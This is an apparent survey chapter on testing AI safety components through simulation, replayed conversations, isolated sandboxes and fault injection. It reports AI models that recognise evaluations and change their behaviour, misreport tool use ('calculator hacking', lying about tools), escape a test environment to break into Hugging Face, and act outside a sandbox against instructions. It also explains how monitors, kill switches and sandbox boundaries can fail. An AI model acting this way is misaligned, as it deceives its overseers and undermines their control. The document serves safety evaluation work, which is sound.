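Li and colleagues argue that less realistic environments make agents look safer, but the comparison they cite is weak evidence for this. Agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of OpenAgentSafety's risky tasks, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu. The OpenAgentSafety range covers only tasks with an opening for unsafe behaviour, while the ToolEmu figure is the lowest rate of any agent. The tasks were also different. Isolating the effect of realism would require running the same cases in both environments.

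Simulation is still the quickest way to try out tools that nobody has built yet or that are too risky to connect. It makes sense to search for failures in simulation and then reproduce them with working software.

### Simulated physical worlds

For robots, the test environment has to include objects and rooms. SafeAgentBench places an agent in a simulated home and gives it 750 tasks, of which 450 are hazardous. The score depends on whether the agent refuses and, if it doesn't, whether it carries out the hazardous task. Li and colleagues report that agents rejected only 5% to 10% of the hazardous instructions. IS-Bench, which has 161 household scenarios containing 388 risks, also checks whether the agent acts in the right order, such as turning off the stove before leaving the house.

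AGENTSAFE, another benchmark of this type, scores perception, planning and execution separately. Some models with strong perception still rejected almost none of the hazardous instructions. Separate scores help when testing components because they show that a plan-checking module might fix this problem but a better camera would not.

A simulation can only produce failures that its physics model allows. Singh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a robot arm that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact on the real machine, because the simulation left out the gripper's imperfections and variations in timing. Before relying on such results, testers need to compare the simulator's forces and timing with measurements from the actual robot.

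### Ethics modules

Developers of ethics modules have used constructed cases for longer than most other developers. Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the ethical governor in simulated military missions. In one, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor stops it from firing because the rules protect the site. This shows that the rule takes effect once the site has been identified as a cemetery. It does not provide an error rate or show whether the aircraft would identify a cemetery from its own sensor data.

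In 2014 Winfield and colleagues tested their consequence engine on small wheeled robots. One robot carried the engine, and others stood in for people heading towards a hole. When one of these was in danger, the robot with the engine moved to intercept it. When two were in danger at once, it failed to save either in 14 of 33 trials (42%) because it kept switching between them until it was too late. With so few trials, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 59%.

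Both of the robot's choices were acceptable, but switching between them caused harm. Testers who check one decision at a time, as De Sanctis and colleagues did with the care robot's 750 cases, would miss this kind of fault. They need cases that run long enough for the module to decide repeatedly.

A more recent example is GuardAgent (2025), which checks another agent's actions against rules. Li and colleagues report an accuracy above 98% on a set of cases about access to healthcare data, one of the few results for a separate component. But accuracy counts misses and false alarms together. If a tenth of the requests in a test set are forbidden, a module can miss a fifth of those and still be 98% accurate.

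Most other recent tests of rule-following concern whole models. ODCV-Bench puts agents in 40 workplace scenarios where breaking an ethical or legal rule would help them reach a performance target. Across the twelve models for which Li and colleagues give results, the share of runs with serious violations ranged from 12% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 67% for Grok 4.20. Some models behaved worse under performance pressure alone than under explicit orders to achieve the result. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind benchmark of physical rules, such as limits on force and reach, on which every leading model broke at least 30% of the constraints. *ARC* is a company preprint that proposes a certification scheme, so Eide and Holt have an interest in that conclusion. Such results are a reason to add a separate module, but they do not show that any particular module works.

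Arnold and Scheutz, in *The “big red button” is too late*, propose tests that continue throughout a system's working life. They argue that an emergency stop comes too late, because someone first has to notice that the system has gone wrong. Their alternative is an "ethical core", a layer of software beneath the AI system that the system can neither see nor alter. It works as follows:

1. At a random moment, the core brings a simulated environment into line with what the system's sensors are reporting.
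2. It copies the system and starts the copy in the simulation, while the original carries on working.
3. A generator produces a scenario with an ethical problem and a known right answer, and the core watches what the copy does.
4. If the copy passes, the core deletes or archives it. If it fails, the core stops both the copy and the original, then uses its own minimal shutdown system to bring any physical machine into a state where it is safe to turn off.

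One example is a rescue robot that earns credit for each injured person it reports. It learns that injuring healthy people is a quick way to have more to report. In the simulation, the robot's copy would injure a simulated person, and the core would stop the real robot.

The proposal depends on the copy being unable to detect that it is in a test. Arnold and Scheutz compare the danger to Volkswagen's diesel engines, which detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. They argue that faking a pass would be very hard, because a generator can easily build a problem and its answer from a set of rules, while working out the answer from the scene alone is much harder. But a system may be able to detect a test without solving the ethical problem, for example because the lighting is wrong or moral crises occur unusually often. The argument also assumes rules that give clear answers,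 and ethics modules often lack such rules.

Arnold and Scheutz offer a design without experimental results, and they accept that passing is no guarantee. They also say that the simulated problem has to be as ethically hard as the ones the system will meet, which can't be checked by making the graphics more realistic.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Some results, such as whether a file still exists, need no judgment because a program can check them. When the result is a conversation or a plan, developers often use a language model as the grader. Graders can also miss harmful results or flag harmless ones. A grader's sensitivity is the share of harmful results it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless results it passes.

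The observed rate of harm therefore mixes real cases with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

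Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 3% of 10,000 transcripts as harmful. The corrected rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 ÷ 0.88, or about 1.1%, so about 114 transcripts are harmful. The grader correctly flags about 102 of them and wrongly flags about 198 others, which means about two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

The raw figure usually overstates how often rare harms occur, but it understates common harms because the grader then misses more real cases than it falsely flags. With this grader, the two kinds of error cancel out when the true rate is about 17%.

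With a pass mark of 2%, the component in this example would fail on the raw figure and pass on the corrected one. But the accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from hand-labelled examples. If the true specificity were 99%, the corrected rate would double to 2.2%. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If the estimates came from 100 harmful and 200 harmless examples, the 95% interval would run from zero to about 3%, too wide to establish that the component meets the pass mark. With 2,000 harmless examples, the interval would narrow to between 0.3% and 1.9%. When harm is rare, false alarms cause most of the uncertainty, so most of the labelling effort should go into harmless cases. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first and using it to decide how to divide the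 rest.

The formula can also give impossible answers. If this grader flagged only 1% of the transcripts, the corrected rate would be negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) warns that this can happen whenever the observed rate is below the false positive rate. The observed rate might be that low by chance, or the specificity might be better than the labelled examples suggested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, which means the grader is hardly better than guessing.

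A grader that misses most failures is particularly dangerous because its reports look reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines graders for agents that handle transactions and uses a sensitivity of about 20% in its calculations. For part of the data, the observed defect rate was zero, and the paper concludes that such a result is not useful for estimating the true rate. At best, testers could widen the bound from the previous section. If the grader is perfect, 300 clean transcripts put the harm rate below 1%, but if it catches one failure in five at random, they only put it below 5%. Even the 5% bound is wrong if the grader cannot detect a whole type of failure.

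The correction also assumes that the grader is as accurate on the test as it was on the labelled examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of reviewers' comments after measuring the grader's accuracy on 164 labelled pairs. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so using the correction on such pairs meant assuming that the error rates carried over. Similarly, in tests of safety components, the harmful requests that get past a classifier are likely to be the subtle ones, and a grader built on a similar model may miss them too. The hand-labelled examples should therefore come from what the component let through.

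### Failures nobody thought of

The main weakness of constructed cases is that they cover only the failures their designers imagined, which even a perfect grader would not fix. For example, when an agent's working memory fills up, its software may summarise the earlier conversation and drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite real incidents in which agents took destructive actions after this happened, but none of the 40 benchmarks tests for this failure.

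Different designers also imagine different failures, so a good result on one set of cases may not carry over to another. Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found that the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed no better than chance. Grok 4.20 did worst on AgentHarm, with 74% of its results unsafe, but best on AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the data that an agent reads. GPT-5.4 was among the safest on AgentHarm, with 4% of its results unsafe, but followed the hidden instructions every time on AgentDojo.

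Generating more cases helps, but people's choices still limit what the tests can find. Petri's auditor can do things the seed's writer didn't expect, but someone had to choose the 181 seeds. Arnold and Scheutz's core would detect the rescue robot's problem only if the generator put a healthy person in the robot's path and counted an injury as a failure, so the designer would already have to suspect that a rescue robot might hurt people.

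## Simulation by replaying recorded conversations

A developer that already has a model in use can test a new model on recorded user conversations instead of invented cases. It can cut a conversation off just before one of the old model's replies, have the new model write that reply, and check the result for harm. By repeating this over many conversations, the developer can forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

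OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues there describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They measured whole models inside OpenAI's products, so the study gives no error rate for any single safety component. The method can be adapted to a separate classifier, with some complications if the classifier blocks requests.

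### From a recording to a forecast

Suppose model Y is in use and model X is due to replace it. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer takes a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y, after software has removed identifying details. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message and deletes the rest.
2. Model X writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the real product.
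3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes the grader's instructions for each kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. If the developer releases X, it runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the results with the forecasts.

Freezing the graders fixes the scoring rules in advance but does not make the graders correct. A grader that fails to detect some kind of deception will miss it both before and after release, so the forecast will appear accurate.

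The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve.

### How good the forecasts were

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, drawn from the deployments of the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about what a tool had returned. They made the GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the outcomes, and reconstructed the forecasts for earlier models afterwards.

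They compared the method with two simpler ones. The first is OpenAI's existing practice of testing new models on difficult prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the 20 categories. The second assumes that each rate will stay as it was for the previous model.

A developer may first want to know whether a problem will get better or worse. Across the nine categories that allow a comparison, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). The simulation was right in all five cases where only one method was. However, three of those five concerned extremism, where no model had produced anything unsafe on the difficult prompts, and the study counted the resulting ties as wrong answers. Only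 four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted all four correctly.

The forecasts of actual rates were useful but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
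|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it also predicted that fabricated facts would halve, and they increased. Across all 20 categories, its forecasts were no better than assuming no change (*p* = 0.66). They were closer than that assumption in 11 categories and further off in nine.

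The test behind that result scores each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed count. If a behaviour occurs *K* times in *N* replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the penalty per reply is:

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] ÷ *N*

Under this rule, underestimating fabricated facts by 2.5 times worsened the score more than underestimating calculator hacking by 21 times, because fabricated facts were much more common. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had the better average. This doesn't justify dropping the category, because the simulation's score also depends heavily on its success in one other category, lying about tools.

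The history of the forecasts is another reason for caution. Williams and colleagues registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and those forecasts did not clearly beat either alternative. After the release, but before looking at the outcomes, they made the simulation more realistic and registered a new set, which beat the difficult prompts convincingly (*p* = 0.006). They then found two mistakes in the figures for the alternatives, and correcting them weakened that result to *p* = 0.047. They say the corrected result should not be treated as confirmatory. To their credit, they published all three versions, including the corrections that made their own method look worse.

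### The 21-fold error

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had carried out a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release if OpenAI had been running it then. It is the study's only example of finding a new misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

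To find out why, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on recordings of its own conversations. Because the users' messages were the ones GPT-5.4 had actually received, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared these replies with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's recorded conversations, which isolated the effect of using old messages. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

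That is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will ask next. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the live product's, and they say they have fixed it. A developer adopting the method should first run the same check, by replaying its current model on that model's own conversations and comparing the result with the known rates.

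The errors also affect the pass mark. If a gate allows 10 incidents per 100,000 replies, a forecast of 8 is not a safe pass when the true rate may be two or three times higher. A forecast of 2 leaves more room, but an error as large as the one for calculator hacking would still put the true rate over the limit.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2.

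Researchers first gave a separate copy of the model a complete record and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. The copy labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of simulated ones. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

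The detector shows that the clues are there, but a model working on a task may not notice them. The researchers therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning. In two groups of alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend), the model explicitly considered that it was being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in production. "Metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee the model, occurred in 62% to 76% of the alignment test runs but only 0.12% of production conversations. On all three measures, the rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

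Evaluation awareness matters most for a safety component that is part of the model, such as refusal training. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and 90% when it doesn't. If it always recognises the test, the measured miss rate will be 1%. But if it treats only 5% of real conversations as tests, the miss rate in use will be about 9.6%. A simple classifier doesn't have this problem, because it gives the same text the same score wherever the text comes from. A monitor built on a reasoning model might behave differently in a test, though, and so might the agent it monitors.

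Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations to some extent. OpenAI found that metagaming increased as it trained o3 and later models to be more capable.

Models can behave worse when they recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports on a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six OpenAI models respect warnings. All six did worse in the test than in comparable real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their performance depended on what they took the test to be for. When they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, they succeeded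 22.8% of the time, presumably because ignoring the warning would be correct in such a test. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones. Still, a developer can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that every test result is too optimistic.

Recorded conversations lack most of the clues that let models recognise invented tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* cites work in which models compared conversations staged by Petri with real ones and rated the staged ones less realistic 95% of the time. But the replay study's low awareness rates depend partly on models writing down their suspicions. If future models stop doing so, the measured rates will fall even if the models still recognise the test.

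### Coding sessions and imitated tools

A recorded chat contains nearly everything the new model needs for its next reply. Coding sessions are harder to replay because the model may take hundreds of actions that read or change files and contact other services. The developer can rarely restore all of those files and services to their original state, and using live systems instead would be too dangerous.

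Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, as ToolEmu does, but gave it much more information. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitating model could consult the original session, so a repeated command could get the same answer as before, including any error message. It also had a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands that needed no outside access. It could search a database of past tool responses and read from network services without changing them.

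To test the realism, the researchers showed another model a real and a simulated continuation of a session and asked it to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a strong result against one judge. The judge and the imitator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may share blind spots, and a more capable model might spot differences that this one missed. A simulation can also look real but produce the wrong amount of misbehaviour, so comparing misbehaviour rates is a more relevant check. GPT-5.4, replayed on its own sessions, misbehaved at roughly the rates seen in real use. OpenAI describes these rates as "just about" within the error bars.

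Inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, as Infobae notes in its account of OpenAI's more recent work. But odd tool behaviour also makes models suspicious in real sessions. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a file that someone has edited since the model last looked at it. Removing every such oddity would therefore make the simulation less realistic.

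OpenAI has continued to use the method. It reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This kind of comparison is more reliable than an absolute forecast because errors in the simulated environment may affect both models similarly.

### A version that outsiders can run

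Outside testers don't have OpenAI's recordings, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with the real rates.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is accurate enough to identify which problems are common, but not to decide a borderline case at a gate.

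The results are worse for work with tools. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely linked to agents. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0 times, but it made the forecasts for concealed uncertainty much worse.

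Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also had published Petri scores, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because ordinary chats reveal something about serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall scores mostly reflect ordinary faults. They also concede that an OpenAI model judging OpenAI models may be "marking its own homework". They got almost the same ranking with a different judge, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

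The same concern applies to the main study, since OpenAI assessed its own models and graders on data that nobody else can inspect. As of late 2026, no outside group seems to have published a replication. The closest independent work is *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), from the digital bank Nubank. Nubank simulates conversations with customer-service agents before testing them on real customers. The simulations caught failed tool calls and a faulty software configuration. But Nubank uses simulation only to screen versions and uses live results to decide what to release, so its experience doesn't show whether forecasts like OpenAI's are accurate.

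### Replaying requests through a separate classifier

For a screening classifier, the developer can skip generating replies. The developer runs recorded requests through the new classifier and compares its decisions with the old one's. Reviewers then need to check only the requests on which the two disagree to learn which classifier makes more mistakes.

A recording, like a labelled test set, doesn't change when the classifier blocks something. Suppose a recorded conversation has ten requests and the new classifier flags the third. The user wrote the fourth after getting an answer to the third. If the third had been blocked, the user might have rephrased it, given up or opened a new account. The recording is therefore valid evidence only up to the first decision that differs from the original one, and the developer should ignore everything after that. If the developer counts all ten requests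 and the classifier flags the last eight, the test records eight alarms where there might have been only one.

The recording also lacks a reply when the old classifier blocked a request that the new one would allow. The developer can have the model write one, as in deployment simulation, and check whether the model's own refusal training would have prevented the harm. To see what users do after the new classifier blocks a request, the developer needs simulated users or a trial with real ones. Shadow mode can't show this either, because the new classifier's decisions have no effect there.

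Recordings also tend to make the miss rate look too low, because the known harmful requests are mostly those that the old classifier caught. Suppose the recordings contain 100 harmful requests, of which the old classifier caught 80. The new one catches 76 of those 80 but only 5 of the 20 that the old one missed. Its miss rate is 5% on the 80 known cases but 19% on all 100. Reviewers therefore have to look for harmful requests among those that the old classifier let through.

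A monitor that only raises alerts is easier to test by replay, because it doesn't affect events until somebody responds. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

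The timing is credible because the agents' actions up to the alert would have been the same. But this was a single incident, and OpenAI knew about it when it ran the test. The replay also can't show how often the system raises false alarms on ordinary work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming as further tests of the same monitors.

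### Rare failures

Replaying more conversations reveals rarer failures, but the numbers soon become impractical. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that it appears at least once in a sample of 1 million is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 9.5%

By the 3/*n* rule, it would take about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million. If one such failure happened to appear in a sample of one million, the estimated rate would be ten times too high. OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it still uses red-teaming for rarer ones.

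The limit is higher for new kinds of misbehaviour, because no one can specify in advance what the audit should look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would find anything that occurred at least ten times in the roughly 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations they checked after release. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would occur about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times with a probability of only 0.5%. If there were up to ten such behaviours, the chance that any of them would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%. The audit found no new kinds of misbehaviour. But the only support for the assumption that ten occurrences are enough is that the audit can detect calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

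Developers can do better by sampling unevenly. Suppose every failure of a certain kind occurs in conversations about computer security, which make up 1% of the total. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 10 million, the rate among security conversations is 1 in 100,000. A sample of a million security conversations would then contain about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100 gives the overall rate. OpenAI has a tool for choosing such samples called LASER, which it describes as combining simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most useful data. Like constructed cases, this method fails if the failures occur somewhere the developer didn't think to look.

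Some failures are missing from the recordings. The study used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and someone planning to misuse the model could easily opt out. It also left out business customers and any conversation with an attached file.

Old recordings also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company's pre-release evaluations had not caught these failures, and it paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. Users had little reason to give earlier models such long tasks, so their conversations would have been a poor guide to how the new model would fail.

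## Connecting the component to the system in an isolated sandbox

A component can pass every simulated and replayed case and still fail when connected to the real system. For example, a company might plan to give its staff an AI agent that reads email, edits files and runs commands, with a classifier that approves or blocks each action before it takes effect. In the simulated tests, the classifier received the full text of every action, but the agent's real software might pass on only a script's name, without its contents. The classifier would then approve scripts it had blocked in testing, even though nobody had changed the classifier.

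Testers look for such faults in a technical sandbox, where they can run the real agent and the real classifier together without giving the agent access to anyone's actual email.

### What real software adds

The missing script is a fault in the code that joins two programs. Permissions cause similar problems. The agent's account may have rights that nobody considered when writing the simulation, such as the right to change the classifier's settings. Or the classifier may have too few rights to open a file it needs to check.

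Some faults appear only under a realistic load. In December 2024, OpenAI had one of the longest outages in its history after it deployed a telemetry service, a program that collects measurements from other software. Webtekno's *OpenAI Tarihindeki En Büyük Kesintinin Nedenini Açıkladı* says the service overloaded the servers that manage the rest of the system. OpenAI noticed the problem a few minutes before it affected customers, but the overload also kept engineers from fixing it quickly. Although the telemetry service was not a safety component, a monitor that gathers records from thousands of agents could cause the same kind of failure. Monitoring also requires about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in Профиль's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.

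Timing can rule a component out. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of a relay that protects an electricity grid and works in four-millisecond cycles. The relay cannot wait for a deepfake detector that needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, which is at least 3,750 cycles. A simulation that pauses the grid while the detector works would hide this problem. The detector might still be useful for checking an operator's commands.

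### The eight parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox formally as a set of eight parts:

S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R)

They illustrate it with a warehouse robot. The table fills in the same parts for the office agent and its classifier.

| Part | Meaning | For the office agent |
|---|---|---|
| U, system under test | What the claim is about | The release version of the classifier, connected to the agent it guards |
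| E, environment | The world around the system | Copies of the mail server, file store and command line, with invented staff |
| B, boundary | What separates the test from everything else | An isolated virtual machine, blocked outward connections, accounts that work only inside |
| C, controllable inputs | What testers can vary | Ordinary and forbidden tasks, emails with malicious instructions, delays and crashes |
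| M, monitors | How testers measure the run | Records of every proposed action, verdict, response time and changed file |
| I, interventions | How testers can step in | A pause, a switch that cuts the network, a reset to the starting state |
| A, evidence | What testers keep afterwards | Logs, software versions, settings, test cases and failed runs |
| R, residual risk | What the test leaves uncovered | Reactions of real staff, unknown flaws in the isolation software |

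The monitors in this list belong to the testers and have to be separate from the classifier, because the classifier's log records which actions it flagged but not which of the approved actions did damage.

In the table, the agent is part of U, so a developer that replaces the agent has a new system under test and needs to rerun the tests.

Filling in the parts can expose a claim that goes beyond the evidence. Singh and colleagues discuss agents tested in WebArena, which provides self-hosted copies of web applications, and ToolSandbox, with simulated tools that remember earlier actions. An agent may complete most of its tasks there, and the testers may have a full record of how. But if nobody has tested whether the permission checks would contain an agent with real accounts, Singh and colleagues grade the support for "safe with real accounts" as absent. The same records can support a narrower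 claim about completing tasks with the sandboxed tools.

### Building the sandbox

The agent should not have real passwords or access keys. Testers create separate accounts that work only inside the sandbox, give each one only the rights the task requires, and make its access tokens expire quickly. Singh and colleagues also want secrets kept out of prompts, logs and screenshots, where the agent or a later reader might find them.

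Next, testers block all outward connections except the few that the tests need, preferably to local copies of outside services. Every permitted service becomes part of the boundary, because an agent that may use a server with internet access may find a way to reach the internet through it. Before each run, a small program inside the sandbox can try to contact an outside address, and the run should start only if the attempt fails. This check catches a wrong setting in seconds, but it won't reveal unknown flaws.

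The files and emails should be copies with the names and other identifying details replaced. Using an exact copy of a customer database protects the original from deletion, but the agent could still expose customers' data by leaking the copy. Testers can also plant invented passwords among the files. Nobody has an innocent reason to use one, so any attempt is a clear sign of misbehaviour. However, if the people in the files and emails are obviously fake, the agent may realise that it is in a test.

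The agent must not be able to alter the logs. Developers usually send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but does not let anyone change old ones. Each entry can also contain a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the one before, so that editing an old entry breaks the chain. Hashes cannot show that a log is complete, because if someone never files a failed run, the chain has no gap. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the work between people with different roles. Numbering the runs in advance also helps, because a missing number is easy to spot.

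Finally, testers need a way to stop the agent that does not rely on the agent's own software. Singh and colleagues point out that a stop command is not independent if it has to wait in the same blocked queue as everything else. OpenAI's Control Room, a system that it announced in November 2026, puts the stop in the inference engines, the software that runs the models. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes how it works:

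1. Each research job gets an identification number from Control Room when it starts.
2. The job sends this number with every request for output from a model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. Once a monitoring system has ordered a stop, the engine refuses all further requests from that job.

OpenAI chose the engines because all the models run through a few standard ones, whereas many teams write the research code and change it often. The stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines store recent permissions for a short time instead of getting a new permission for each request.

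Control Room cuts off only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the rest of the job may keep running, so a file transfer the agent has already started might continue. A sandbox therefore also needs a way to cut off network access. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not published independent performance results or said how often false alerts have stopped a job.

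### One sandbox for behaviour, another for security

The testers of the office agent need to run two tests with conflicting requirements. To measure how often the classifier makes mistakes in ordinary work, they need a realistic office with many services and all the usual safeguards. They also need to find out whether a determined agent could disable the classifier or escape. For that test, the agent has to try as hard as it can, perhaps with other safeguards switched off, and every additional service gives it another possible way out.

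One proposal is to build a separate sandbox for each purpose. The behaviour sandbox would contain lifelike data and working copies of office services, and would be used to measure miss rates and false alarm rates. The security sandbox would have no outside connection and nothing worth stealing, and would be used to find weaknesses to fix. Singh and colleagues list agent sandboxes and security sandboxes as different types. They say the two can be combined, but warn that this can open a new route across the boundary.

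Two sandboxes cost more to maintain, and the agent may act differently in each. The behaviour sandbox also needs strong isolation, because agents sometimes try to get out during ordinary work. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI's model for long-running tasks, which the company paused in July 2026, looked for ways to act outside its sandbox when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped. The model also posted to public pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, although its instructions limited it to the messaging service Slack.

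### Delaying, crashing and overloading the component

Fault injection means causing failures on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. Testers can slow the classifier down, crash it in the middle of a task, give it damaged input or send it more actions than it can check.

They then record what happens to the actions that are waiting for a verdict. The system fails open if those actions go ahead and fails closed if it blocks them. A system that fails open has a higher miss rate than the classifier had in its own tests. For example, if a classifier misses 5% of harmful actions and is out of service 1% of the time, a system that fails open would miss 5.95% overall, enough to fail a test that allows at most 5%.

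Overload can do much more damage than a rare crash. Suppose the classifier can check 100 actions a second, the agents send 120, and the system cancels any check that takes longer than half a second. Once a queue builds up, one action in six is never classified. The table shows the effect on a classifier with a 5% miss rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate.

| | Harmful actions let through | Legitimate actions blocked |
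|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 5% | 0.1% |
| Overload, failing open | 20.8% | 0.08% |
| Overload, failing closed | 4.2% | 16.8% |

Failing closed is usually the better choice for a software agent. If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines refuse all requests until it is working again. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, this rule first applied to research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

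But blocking everything can be unsafe. The care robot's ethics module can order the robot to call a nurse, so a robot that freezes when the module crashes may leave a sick patient without help. The robot needs a simple backup, such as a fixed rule to call a nurse whenever the module stops responding. Frequent blocking also gives people a reason to bypass the safeguard. OpenAI checks continuously for models running outside Control Room, and testers of other components could run similar checks.

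Recovery also needs testing. Singh and colleagues recommend injecting out-of-date commands and delays, and checking that a recovering system does not regain powers it should have lost. In the office example, the agent might have 50 actions waiting when the classifier crashes. After the restart, the system should check them again and drop any that a person has cancelled in the meantime.

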